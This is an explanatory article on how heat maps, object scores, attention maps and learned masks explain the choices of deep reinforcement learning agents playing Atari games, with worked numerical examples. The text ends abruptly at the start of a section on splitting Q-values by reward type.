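# Visual explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents in Atari games

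## What does an Atari agent work with when it chooses an action?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, chooses the actions. Researchers have long trained and compared these agents on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and the agents outscore people on many of them. But the network outputs only a short list of numbers, which doesn't explain why it chose an action. Visual explanations are meant to help with this by using heat maps over the screen, charts of expected reward, pictures of the network's internal activity, or altered game frames. Judging them requires some knowledge of the network's inputs and outputs.

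### The Arcade Learning Environment

Agents play Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), software built on Stella, an open-source emulator of the console. The emulator produces 60 frames a second, each 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in a palette of 128 colours. The agent chooses one of 18 actions, which combine nine joystick positions with pressing or not pressing the fire button. Its reward is normally the change in the game score. The software can also save the exact state of a game and restore it later, so an experimenter can return to the same moment and change one thing.

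The agent's input does not list the objects on the screen. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) note in *JAXtari* that the original software has no built-in way to extract objects or modify a game, and their faster reimplementation adds both. In the original, a researcher who wants to erase a ghost from Ms. Pac-Man must first locate it.

The environment is nearly exhausted as a contest for high scores. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, acknowledges its reputation as "saturated" but argues that it is still good for studying how agents work. It also has new uses. For example, *AtariBench* (2026) runs vision-language models, which take in both images and text, on 20 of the environment's games.

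The Atari console had no source of randomness, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen, and the cause of a move may then not be on the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) introduced "sticky actions" as a remedy. The emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent has just sent, so the move a viewer sees is not always the one the agent chose. The current documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, gives a default probability of 25% for the newest version.

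### From screen to action

Many later agents follow the pattern set by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their program converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 110 by 84 pixels and crops it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. It then stacks the last four frames into one input, because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going. The stack passes through a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, each responding to a particular local pattern. The first layer has 16 filters and the second has 32. A third layer of 256 units combines their responses, and the last layer has one output for each action the game allows.

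The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes Atari agents as learning end to end, from raw pixels to joystick actions, without hand-crafted features. This also makes their choices hard to explain. The network isn't given definitions of objects such as a ball or a paddle, so none of its units is labeled as representing one.

Under the defaults that Castro describes, an agent chooses an action once every four frames, and the emulator repeats that action in between. The agent receives the last two of the four frames merged into one by taking the higher value at each pixel. Machado and colleagues explain that the frames are merged because Atari games often drew an object only on every other frame and relied on the slow fade of 1970s televisions to hide the flicker. In Space Invaders, Mnih and colleagues had to skip three frames instead of their usual four, because with a skip of four the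 lasers blinked in step with the skipping and vanished from the agent's input. At the usual skip of four, the agent makes fifteen decisions a second, and its stack of frames reaches back about a quarter of a second.

A person watching the game therefore sees a different picture from the network's input, which lacks colour and fine detail. A heat map laid over one full-colour frame has to represent a stack of four grey frames.

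Other agents receive one frame at a time and keep a memory of earlier frames. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, replaced one layer of the network with a recurrent layer, whose units pass their activity from one step to the next. On nine standard games, the recurrent agent did about as well on average as the one with stacked frames. Its action depends partly on this memory, which an overlay on the current frame cannot show.

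Researchers disagree about whether four frames are enough. Hausknecht and Stone examined 49 commonly used games and found none in which the last four frames left out essential information. Castro argues that the screens are still only partial observations of the game, and notes that scores change markedly when researchers alter how frames are stacked or skipped. His result shows that recent history matters to the agent, but it does not by itself show that four frames leave something out.

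### Reward, value and advantage

A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action, often a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action $a$ in state $s$. Training aims at a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discounted return from time $t$ is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used 0.99. At that setting a reward that comes a hundred decisions later, or about seven seconds of play, counts for 37% of its face value.

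Three quantities follow from the return. The Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. The state value is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each action. The advantage is the difference between the two:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a,\, \pi]$$

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

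$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the action is better than the policy's average in that state. If the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the state value equals that Q-value. The best action then has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative advantage.

None of these numbers are game points. Mnih and colleagues replaced each positive reward in training with 1 and each negative reward with −1 so that they could use the same settings for every game. A target worth 1,000 points therefore counted no more than one worth 10. Many later agents do the same. The final score also involves no discounting. A chart of expected reward can therefore confuse someone who reads it as a forecast of the score, even if it represents the network correctly.

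### Two kinds of agent

The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues built in 2013, outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. Training repeatedly moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. During play the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a small share of random moves (5% in the 2013 tests), which have no reason behind them. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that a later DQN beat earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the brick wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall.

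In the 2016 actor-critic design of Mnih and colleagues, the actor outputs a probability for each action and the critic outputs a single number, the estimated state value. The two share every layer except the last. Training makes an action more likely in similar states if it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it turns out worse. When playing, the agent chooses actions using the actor's probabilities, not the critic's estimate.

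The type of agent limits what a display can show. A DQN estimates the expected reward for each action (its Q-value), so a display can show these estimates directly as a bar chart. An actor-critic agent produces only action probabilities and one overall value, so it has no Q-values to chart.

### Why this action, and why this value?

In a hypothetical state with three possible actions, a DQN assigns a Q-value of 10.0 to left, 10.4 to right and 9.9 to up, so the agent goes right. All three values are close to 10, which means that the situation is good whatever the agent does next. The choice depends only on the differences between the values, and right is just 0.4 higher than left. If every Q-value fell by 9, the agent would still go right.

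Now suppose an experimenter can erase either of two objects from the screen and run the network again.

| Screen | Left | Right | Up | Action chosen | State value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10.0 | 10.4 | 9.9 | right | 10.4 |
| Without object A | 7.0 | 7.4 | 6.9 | right | 7.4 |
| Without object B | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.9 | left | 10.0 |

Object A accounts for 3.0 of the Q-value for going right and object B for only 0.6. A display that ranks objects by their effect on this Q-value alone would rank A far above B, even though only B makes a difference to what the agent does. Explaining an action is different from explaining its value, and a display needs to make clear which of the two it is for.

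An actor-critic agent in the same state might choose left with probability 0.2, right with 0.7 and up with 0.1. With the Q-values above, the state value would be 10.27 and the advantages would be −0.27, 0.13 and −0.37. The agent would output the probabilities and an estimate of the state value near 10.27, but not the Q-values.

In practice, the gap in value between the best and second-best actions can be much smaller. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) found that it averaged about 0.04 in the submarine game Seaquest, where the average state value was about 15. They warn that when the gap is this small relative to the state value, a little noise in training can reorder the actions and make the agent switch abruptly between them.

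Wang and colleagues split the network into one stream for the state value and another for the advantages, then added the two to obtain Q-values. This let them draw a separate heat map for each stream in the driving game Enduro. The value map lit up along the road, especially at the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score display. The advantage map stayed mostly dark while the road was clear and lit up when a car was directly ahead. These maps show only two moments from one game, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it. They are consistent with what an advantage measures, since steering left or right makes little difference when no car is near. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) likewise has separate maps for the actor and the critic, in different colours.

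### What a display can cover

A local explanation concerns one decision, such as why the agent went right in this frame. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole, including what the agent tends to do and what it is trying to achieve. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and adds a level in between, the explanation of a particular sequence of play. Going from local explanations to a global one is hard because five minutes of play contain 4,500 decisions at fifteen a second, and nobody can study a picture for each. A strategy inferred from a few frames is a generalisation that other frames may contradict.

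Displays also differ in what they show. Many mark parts of the input, usually with a saliency map, a heat map over the screen that shows how strongly each region influenced an output. Some show internal activity. Hausknecht and Stone collected the game sequences that most strongly activated individual memory units and found units that responded when the agent missed the ball in Pong. Others show expected reward, which Mnih and colleagues plotted over 30 frames of Seaquest. It jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked just before the torpedo hit and then fell. A display can also show alternatives, such as a slightly altered frame in which the agent would act differently. Saulières notes that these counterfactual explanations are still rare in reinforcement learning.

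### Three standards of success

Fidelity is the extent to which a display matches what the network computes, and only tests on the network can establish it. Whether people find the display clear or convincing is a separate question, as is whether it helps them with tasks such as predicting the agent's next move or spotting a flaw. A viewer may like a display but learn nothing from it.

Researchers have not always distinguished an explanation's fidelity from its clarity. Greydanus and colleagues ask for both: explanations should come directly from the original policy, and an untrained person should be able to read them. These aims can conflict. They computed their maps from the actor's raw scores, before the network converts these into probabilities, because the maps came out sharper. That is a good reason if the aim is a readable picture, but sharpness is not evidence that the picture is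 more accurate. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) first judged "by visual inspection" that maps of whole objects were more transparent than maps of pixels. They then tested the object maps on 40 people, which is the kind of evidence a claim about usefulness needs.

In the three-action example, a heat map of the state value would mark object A strongly and object B faintly. The map would be faithful to the network, and viewers might well find it persuasive, but it would not help them predict that the agent turns left once object B is gone.

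## Which parts of the screen influenced the choice?

The heat map in that example could mark object A or object B, depending on how it is calculated. Saulières lists 32 works on saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents. Fifteen use attention mechanisms, which weight parts of the image inside the network. Ten alter the image and measure the effect, and seven use gradients. Each method defines influence differently, so two correctly computed maps can highlight different parts of the same frame.

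### Gradients

A trained network is a function with known weights, so calculus gives the rate at which any output changes with any pixel. To make a gradient map, a researcher runs the network on the current frames, picks one output $y$, such as the Q-value for going right, and works backwards through the layers with the chain rule. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights. Here it continues to the input and yields a derivative for each pixel $x_i$, whose size sets the brightness of the map:

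$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Wang and colleagues made their two Enduro maps this way, one from the state value and the other from the advantage of the best action. A stack of four 84 by 84 frames has 28,224 such derivatives, so a map has to show those for one frame or combine those for all four.

Greydanus and colleagues developed a different method because raw gradient maps are usually hard to read. They explain that the gradient points to the tiny change in the pixels that would alter the output fastest, and that this change need not resemble anything that happens in the game. It may brighten one pixel and darken the next, and the map then shows speckle instead of objects such as ghosts or pellets.

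A derivative also describes only very small changes. Suppose a unit in the network responds more strongly as a pellet gets brighter, but levels off at half brightness. The derivative is zero for a fully bright pellet, so the map stays dark there, even though erasing the pellet would change the output.

One remedy for the speckle, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over several copies of the input, each with different random noise added. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used 20 copies in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. On their own versions of Pong, both the plain and the smoothed maps still put more than 60% of their total on the background. The background fills most of the screen, but putting so much of the total there makes the ball and paddles hard to pick out.

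### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, a method from image classification, avoids much of the speckle by stopping before it reaches the pixels. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, applied it to an actor-critic agent. It starts from the last convolutional layer, whose filters each produce a feature map, a small grid that records where on the screen the filter responded. Let $L^k_{ij}$ be the response of filter $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, and $h^a$ the actor's raw score for action $a$, before its conversion into a probability. Averaging the derivatives over the $Z$ cells of the grid gives each filter a weight for that action:

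$$\alpha^a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial h^a}{\partial L^k_{ij}}$$

The method then adds up the feature maps with these weights and enlarges the result to the size of the screen:

$$L^a = \mathrm{ELU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^a_k L^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM originally used ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero. Weitkamp and colleagues replaced it with ELU because ReLU units can get stuck at zero. ELU leaves positive values unchanged and compresses negative ones into the range between −1 and 0.

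The weights differ from action to action, so one frame yields separate maps for left, right and up. The averaging makes these maps smooth but coarse. For example, the network that Greydanus and colleagues used has four convolutional layers that each halve the picture's width and height, reducing it from 80 by 80 pixels to a 5 by 5 grid. A Grad-CAM map of that agent would have 25 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, so a ball would share its cell with whatever was near it.

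A map also cannot mark parts of the screen that never reach the network. Weitkamp and colleagues note that their preprocessing removes the score display from the input in most games. A viewer who sees the map on top of the full screen might conclude that the agent sees the score but ignores it.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the output as a quantity to share out. It begins with the output's value, divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels. In the general form that Beylier and colleagues give, unit $i$ receives

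$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the layer above and $q_{ij}$ measures how much unit $i$ contributed to it. If three units contributed 5, 3 and 2 to a unit with relevance 1, they receive 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

Versions differ in how they define the contribution $q_{ij}$. For Atari agents, Beylier and colleagues multiplied a unit's activity by the weight of its connection and counted only the positive results. Their maps therefore show evidence for an output but not evidence against it. In the first layer they used the squared weights alone, so even a black pixel, whose activity is zero, can receive a share.

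Huber, Schiller and André (2019) proposed a selective variant for game-playing agents in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. In the convolutional layers, this variant passes a unit's relevance only to the input that contributed most. In the example, the first of the three units would receive all the relevance. The resulting map is sparser and easier to read, but it omits the smaller contributions even when they add up to half of the total.

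Of the methods that Beylier and colleagues compared on their Pong games, relevance propagation placed the largest share of relevance on objects. But even a sharp map can reflect the value of the state rather than the reason for the choice. Suppose the Q-value is 10.4 for going right and 10.0 for going left. If the calculation starts from the Q-value for going right, it distributes all 10.4 across the screen, although only 0.4 separates the two actions.

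Beylier and colleagues also used these maps to summarize a whole agent. They collected 50 inputs and labelled the pixels of each object, using positions stored in the console's memory to locate the moving ones. For each input, they found the units in the last hidden layer that together carry 90% of the output's relevance and traced each one back to the pixels. They then added up the relevance inside each object and averaged over the inputs to get shares for the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score. Because the inputs stay the same throughout training, any change in the shares comes from the network's weights. However, someone has to define the objects in advance, and quantities such as the distance between two objects or the speed of a ball are hard to label.

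### Altering the screen

Perturbation methods change a region of the screen, run the network again and compare the outputs, instead of computing gradients. Each method requires choosing how to change the region and how to turn the change in output into a score.

Greydanus and colleagues blur the region. If $I_t$ is the current frame, the altered frame is

$$I'_t = (1-M)\odot I_t + M\odot B_t$$

Here $B_t$ is the frame after a Gaussian blur 3 pixels wide, and $M$ is a soft-edged spot centred on pixel $(i,j)$, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result shows the blurred frame inside the spot and the original frame outside it. If the spot falls on the ball in Pong, the ball smears out and its position becomes uncertain.

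The score for the actor is half the squared change in its raw action scores $\pi_u$, also called logits. The score for the critic is half the squared change in the state value:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac12\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2$$

$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac12\,\big(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\big)^2$$

$I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of all frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest frame altered. Greydanus and colleagues compute the scores at every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 positions on their 80 by 80 input. They enlarge the two grids to the size of the screen and add the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red. The actor and the critic share a network, so one run is enough for both maps.

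They chose blurring because a plain grey square would hide an object but also add sharp edges to which the network might respond. The change in the logits approximates a derivative in the direction of blurring a small area, so it avoids the meaningless directions that make raw gradients speckled. But blurring has almost no effect on an area of even colour, so the middle of a solid wall will score near zero even if the agent depends on the wall. A low score can also mean that the agent already has the information in memory from earlier frames, which stay sharp.

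Occlusion is simpler. It covers one small square at a time with a single colour and records how far the Q-value $q$ of the chosen action falls:

$$S = q(I) - q(I')$$

Black suits Atari because many games have a dark background, so a black square nearly erases whatever it covers. Object saliency uses the same subtraction for whole objects. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested occlusion with squares 1 to 10 pixels wide, the blur method and three other methods.

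Hiding one region at a time can miss a cause when another has the same effect. If two ghosts each block the left-hand corridor, hiding either one leaves the corridor dangerous, so the outputs barely change and both ghosts score near zero. RISE and LIME, two methods from image classification, hide many regions at once.

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) makes $N$ random masks. Each starts as a coarse grid whose cells are 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the method enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the frame. Multiplying the frame by the mask darkens the cells with a 0. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each:

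$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) first divides the frame into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It blacks out different combinations of patches, records the outputs, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are visible. Altered frames closer to the original count for more in the fit. Each patch's score is its weight in the linear model. The scores depend heavily on how the frame is divided, because every pixel in a patch gets the same score, and a patch may contain both a bullet and the empty space around it. A linear model also cannot represent the two ghosts properly, since the effect of hiding one depends on whether the other is visible.

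### Scoring the change

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) also altered regions of the screen but scored the effect differently. They objected that existing maps mark features that change the value of every action alike, and features that matter only to actions the agent did not take. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has one term to address each problem.

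It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to one, using the softmax function, and measures how much the share of the chosen action $\hat a$ falls when the frame changes from $s$ to $s'$:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

If every Q-value drops by the same amount, the shares stay as they were and $\Delta p$ is zero. The second term leaves out the chosen action, computes shares for the remaining ones, and compares these shares before and after using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when they are identical and grows without limit. SARFA turns it into a similarity $K$ between 0 and 1, and the final score is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, which is low if either of them is low:

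$$K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

The three-action example, with the same starting Q-values as before, shows how much depends on the scoring method. Suppose that hiding the score digits lowers all three Q-values by 3, hiding a pellet lowers only the Q-value for right by 1, and hiding a ghost on the left raises only the Q-value for left by 1. Suppose also that blurring a region has the same effect as blacking it out, so any disagreement comes from the scoring alone.

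| Hidden region | Left | Right | Up | Action chosen | Blur score | Occlusion | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10.4 | 9.9 | right | | | |
| Score digits | 7.0 | 7.4 | 6.9 | right | 13.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Pellet | 10.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Ghost | 11.0 | 10.4 | 9.9 | left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The blur score is half the sum of the squared changes in the outputs. It is 13.5 for the digits (half of 9 + 9 + 9) and 0.5 for the pellet (half of 1). The occlusion score uses only the Q-value for right, which falls by 3 without the digits and by 1 without the pellet. Both methods score the digits higher than the pellet, although hiding the digits doesn't change the choice.

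SARFA reverses the order, scoring the pellet above the digits. Without the digits, the action "right" keeps its share of 0.44, so $\Delta p$ and the score are zero. Without the pellet, its share falls from 0.439 to 0.224, while the balance between "left" and "up" does not change, so $K$ is 1. The pellet's score is the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.216, which is about 0.35.

The first two scores mix the value of the state with the choice of action, and the larger effect mostly determines the score. This can happen with an actor-critic agent too. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the action probabilities, but the blur score includes that shift. If Greydanus and colleagues had compared probabilities instead of logits, the digits would score 0 and the pellet about 0.03.

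RISE and LIME agree with occlusion when they use the Q-value of the chosen action. If the regions' effects are additive and each region is visible half the time, RISE gives scores of 9.9 for the digits, 8.9 for the pellet and 8.4 for an irrelevant patch of background. LIME's linear model recovers weights of 3 for the digits and 1 for the pellet.

The ghost example shows a weakness in occlusion. Hiding the ghost makes the agent turn left, but occlusion gives the ghost a score of zero because the Q-value for right does not change. SARFA gives it 0.25. By Puri and colleagues' criterion of relevance, the score should be low because hiding the ghost changes the Q-value of an action the agent did not take. But someone who asks why the agent did not go left needs to know about the ghost. The relevance penalty makes little difference here, since $K$ is 0.90 and the score would be 0.26 if $K$ were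 1.

SARFA also depends on the scale of the Q-values. Multiplying every number in the table by ten leaves the agent's choices unchanged but raises the pellet's score from 0.35 to 0.99, so scores from games with different reward scales are not comparable. The formula also assumes that hiding a region makes the chosen action less likely. If the action becomes more likely, $\Delta p$ is negative and the score can fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that Puri and colleagues specify.

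Anyone reimplementing SARFA should take $K$ from its original paper. The appendix to Huber and colleagues' paper defines $K$ as the divergence itself. That would give the pellet a score of zero, because hiding the pellet doesn't change the balance between the other actions. The formula doesn't show which version their program used.

### Attention inside the agent

All these methods examine an agent after training. A designer can instead build the network so that it must produce an attention map to choose an action. Mott, Zoran and colleagues did this for 57 Atari games in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019). They argue that altering the image cannot reveal some kinds of behaviour, such as a decision that depends on something being absent from the frame.

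The first part of their network turns the frame into a grid of cells. Each cell has a key, a list of numbers for matching, and a value, a list of numbers to pass on. A recurrent network with a memory then produces four queries, using only its state from the previous step. For each query $q$, the agent multiplies the query with the key $K_{ij}$ of every cell, number by number, and adds up the products. A softmax turns the sums into weights that add up to one across the grid:

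$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_l q_l K_{ijl}\big)}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp\big(\sum_l q_l K_{i'j'l}\big)}$$

The answer to the query is the average of the cells' values, weighted by $A_{ij}$: $a_c = \sum_{ij} A_{ij} V_{ijc}$. The recurrent network produces the policy and the state value from the four answers, the queries, the last action and the last reward. It has no other access to the current frame. The display shows the weights $A_{ij}$ as bright areas over the screen, with one map per query.

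Averaging over the grid would lose all information about location, so Mott and colleagues attach 64 fixed numbers to each cell that encode its location. A query can then match content, location or both. Researchers can also check whether content or location had more influence on each attention map.

The design did not lower the agent's scores. On a scale where 100% is a human player's score, its median over the games was 407%, compared with 285% for a similar agent without attention or memory and 45% for one with memory alone. The queries also mattered. On seven games, Mott and colleagues trained two variants whose attention did not depend on the agent's memory, and these scored much lower on six of them.

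A cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the action, which is a stronger guarantee than any method applied after training can give. Bright cells are harder to interpret because the first part of the network has convolutional layers and its own memory, so a cell can carry information from neighbouring areas and earlier frames. The weights also show where the agent takes information from but not how that information affects the action. In the three-action example, the score digits and the pellet could be equally bright even though only the pellet affects the choice. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story".

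Other designs address parts of this problem. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an Atari agent whose attention masks show the policy and the state value separately, as the two blur maps do. In *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018), Yang, Bai and colleagues added attention to Rainbow, an improved DQN. Saulières singles out their work for identifying whole regions, where most methods mark individual pixels. He also describes a design by Liu and colleagues (2022) that places an attention module after every convolutional layer and combines the modules' outputs into one map. Beylier and colleagues also list *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) as a design with built-in attention units. None of these designs can explain an existing agent, because the attention has to be part of the agent during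 training.

### Learned masks

A learned mask works with an existing agent but comes from a second network. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, call their version VisionMask. They record the agent's frames and actions, then train an image-segmentation network to produce one mask $m_a$ for each possible action, with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask for action $a$ determines which parts of the frame $s$ stay visible:

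$$s_a = s\odot m_a + r\odot(1-m_a)$$

The filler $r$ is the background of the game, which worked better overall than black, the average colour or a blur when they compared the four on Super Mario Bros., a game for a later console. The agent runs on the masked frames with its own weights frozen, and training adjusts the mask network to reduce a sum of three penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_a + \lambda_{ne}\mathcal{L}_{ne} + \lambda_{area}\mathcal{L}_{area}$$

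The first penalty is low when the agent still prefers its real action after seeing only what that action's mask leaves visible, and prefers a different action when shown only what the masks for other actions leave visible. The second is low when the agent has no preference among actions given only the leftover parts of the frame. The third, $\mathcal{L}_{area}$, keeps the average mask close to a target size, because otherwise the network could satisfy the other two by leaving everything visible. A target of a tenth of the screen gave the best results.

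Because the mask covers the whole frame, it can capture regions that matter only in combination. In the three-action example, a mask for right has to keep both the pellet and the ghost, since the agent turns left if either disappears. The mask might also keep the score digits, even though they make no difference to the choice, because they raise the raw score for right by 3 and part of the first penalty compares that score under the different masks.

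Zuo and colleagues report that agents in three Atari games, given only the masked frame, chose their original action 98.7% to 99.6% of the time. The training optimises for something close to this, so the result is stronger evidence that the training worked than that the masks are faithful. A mask network might also learn an arrangement of visible patches that triggers the original action for reasons unrelated to how the agent normally chooses.

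*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains masks for separate types of reward, rather than separate actions, in Gopher and Ms. Pacman. Its reward predictions become less accurate when the reward types depend on one another.

### Cost and access

Huber and colleagues timed the perturbation methods on one GeForce GTX TITAN X graphics card. They searched for the settings that gave the most faithful maps in at most three seconds per map, so the similar times below partly reflect that limit. The numbers of runs depend on the chosen settings, such as 42 by 42 squares for occlusion.

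| Method | What it needs from the agent | Work for one map | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM, relevance propagation | all weights and internal activity | one pass forward and one back | not timed |
| Blur score | every action score, and the state value for the critic's map | 784 runs | 2.6 s |
| Occlusion | Q-value of the chosen action | 1,764 runs | 2.8 s |
| SARFA | every Q-value | 1,764 runs | 3.0 s |
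| RISE | Q-value of the chosen action | 1,000 runs | 1.5 s |
| LIME | Q-value of the chosen action | 1,000 to 2,000 runs | 1.7 to 2.8 s |
| Built-in attention | an agent designed and trained with it | none beyond normal play | not timed |
| VisionMask | gradients through the agent during training, then only its frames and actions | one run of the mask network | not timed |

At three seconds a map, mapping the 4,500 decisions in five minutes of play would take almost four hours. Making the maps finer by shrinking the occlusion square from two pixels to one raises the time per map from 2.8 to 10.9 seconds, and the slowest version of LIME took 33.6. Gradients, relevance propagation, built-in attention and learned masks are better candidates for a display that keeps up with the game. Learned masks take most of their computing time up front, in training. Ten rounds on Super Mario Bros. took about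 40 minutes, and every new agent needs its own mask network.

Researchers often describe perturbation methods as suitable for black-box agents because the methods require no knowledge of the weights. However, a recording of a game is not enough, since the methods require feeding altered frames to the agent and reading its numerical outputs. For an actor-critic agent, occlusion and SARFA must use action scores or probabilities instead of Q-values, so the map describes preferences among actions rather than expected reward.

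## Can the display name objects and rewards instead of pixels?

Some methods explain the agent's move in terms of the game. They score whole objects, split the Q-value into types of reward, or use a simpler model, whose rules a person can follow, to imitate the agent. These explanations are easier to read than a heat map, which leaves the viewer to work out that a bright patch is a ghost and whether that ghost counts for or against the move. But someone usually has to decide beforehand what counts as an object or a type of reward.

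### Scoring whole objects

Iyer and colleagues locate objects by template matching. A template is a small picture of one object, such as a ghost or a cherry. The program slides it across the screen and records an object wherever the two are similar enough. It then paints that object over with the background colour and runs the network again. The object saliency for the chosen action $a$ is

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

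where $s$ is the original state and $s_o$ is the state without the object. A positive $w$ marks a "good" object, whose presence raises the expected reward, and a negative $w$ marks a "bad" one. If the Q-value for going right is 10.4 with a ghost on the screen and 12.0 without it, the ghost has a $w$ of −1.6. The map shows each object as a recognisable shape, shaded according to its $w$.

Iyer and colleagues count $2k$ runs of the network for $k$ objects, but $k+1$ are enough because the run on the unaltered screen is the same each time. Ms. Pacman has more than 150 objects, according to *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), so it would need roughly 150 runs, compared with 1,764 for occlusion with small squares. At the speed Huber and colleagues measured for occlusion, these runs would take about a quarter of a second, plus the time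 to find the objects.

Painting an object out can go wrong in several ways. A template matches only one appearance of an object, so the ghosts in Ms. Pacman, which turn blue after the agent eats a power pellet, need a second template. An object erased from only the newest of the four stacked frames remains in the other three. Iyer and colleagues' agents also receive extra input layers that mark the pixels of each type of object, so a ghost must be erased from its layer too. Even a clean erasure can produce a screen that never occurs in play, such as a maze without Ms. Pacman, and the network's output for such a screen may mean little.

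In *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Sundar (2018) finds objects without templates. The program groups neighbouring pixels of similar brightness into objects. To remove an object, it fills the gap from the surrounding pixels, working inwards from the edge. In one frame of Frostbite, where the player jumps between rows of ice, the tile with the strongest positive influence was in the bottom row, and the agent jumped down to it. Sundar reverses the subtraction used in the template method, so a helpful object has a negative score in these maps instead of a positive one.

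Sundar also turned the scores for Ms. Pacman into sentences. A set of rules picks the object that most supports the current move, gives its direction, and uses the shortest path through the maze to check whether the agent is approaching it. The word "supports" can mislead, because $w$, like the occlusion score, reflects the value of the state as well as the choice of action. Subtracting the object's $w$ for the runner-up action corrects this. In the three-action example near the start, object A then scores 3.0 − 3.0 = 0 for right against left, and object B scores 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

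The rewards used in training also limit what the map can show. Iyer and colleagues divided rewards by the largest one in the game instead of clipping them to 1, because clipping makes different objects hard to distinguish.

### Splitting the Q-value by type of reward

An object map can show that a cherry matters without showing what the agent stands to gain or lose by each move. Reward decomposition addresses this. If the reward at every step is a sum over a set of types $C$, such as dots, fruit and ghosts, then the discounted total splits in the same way:

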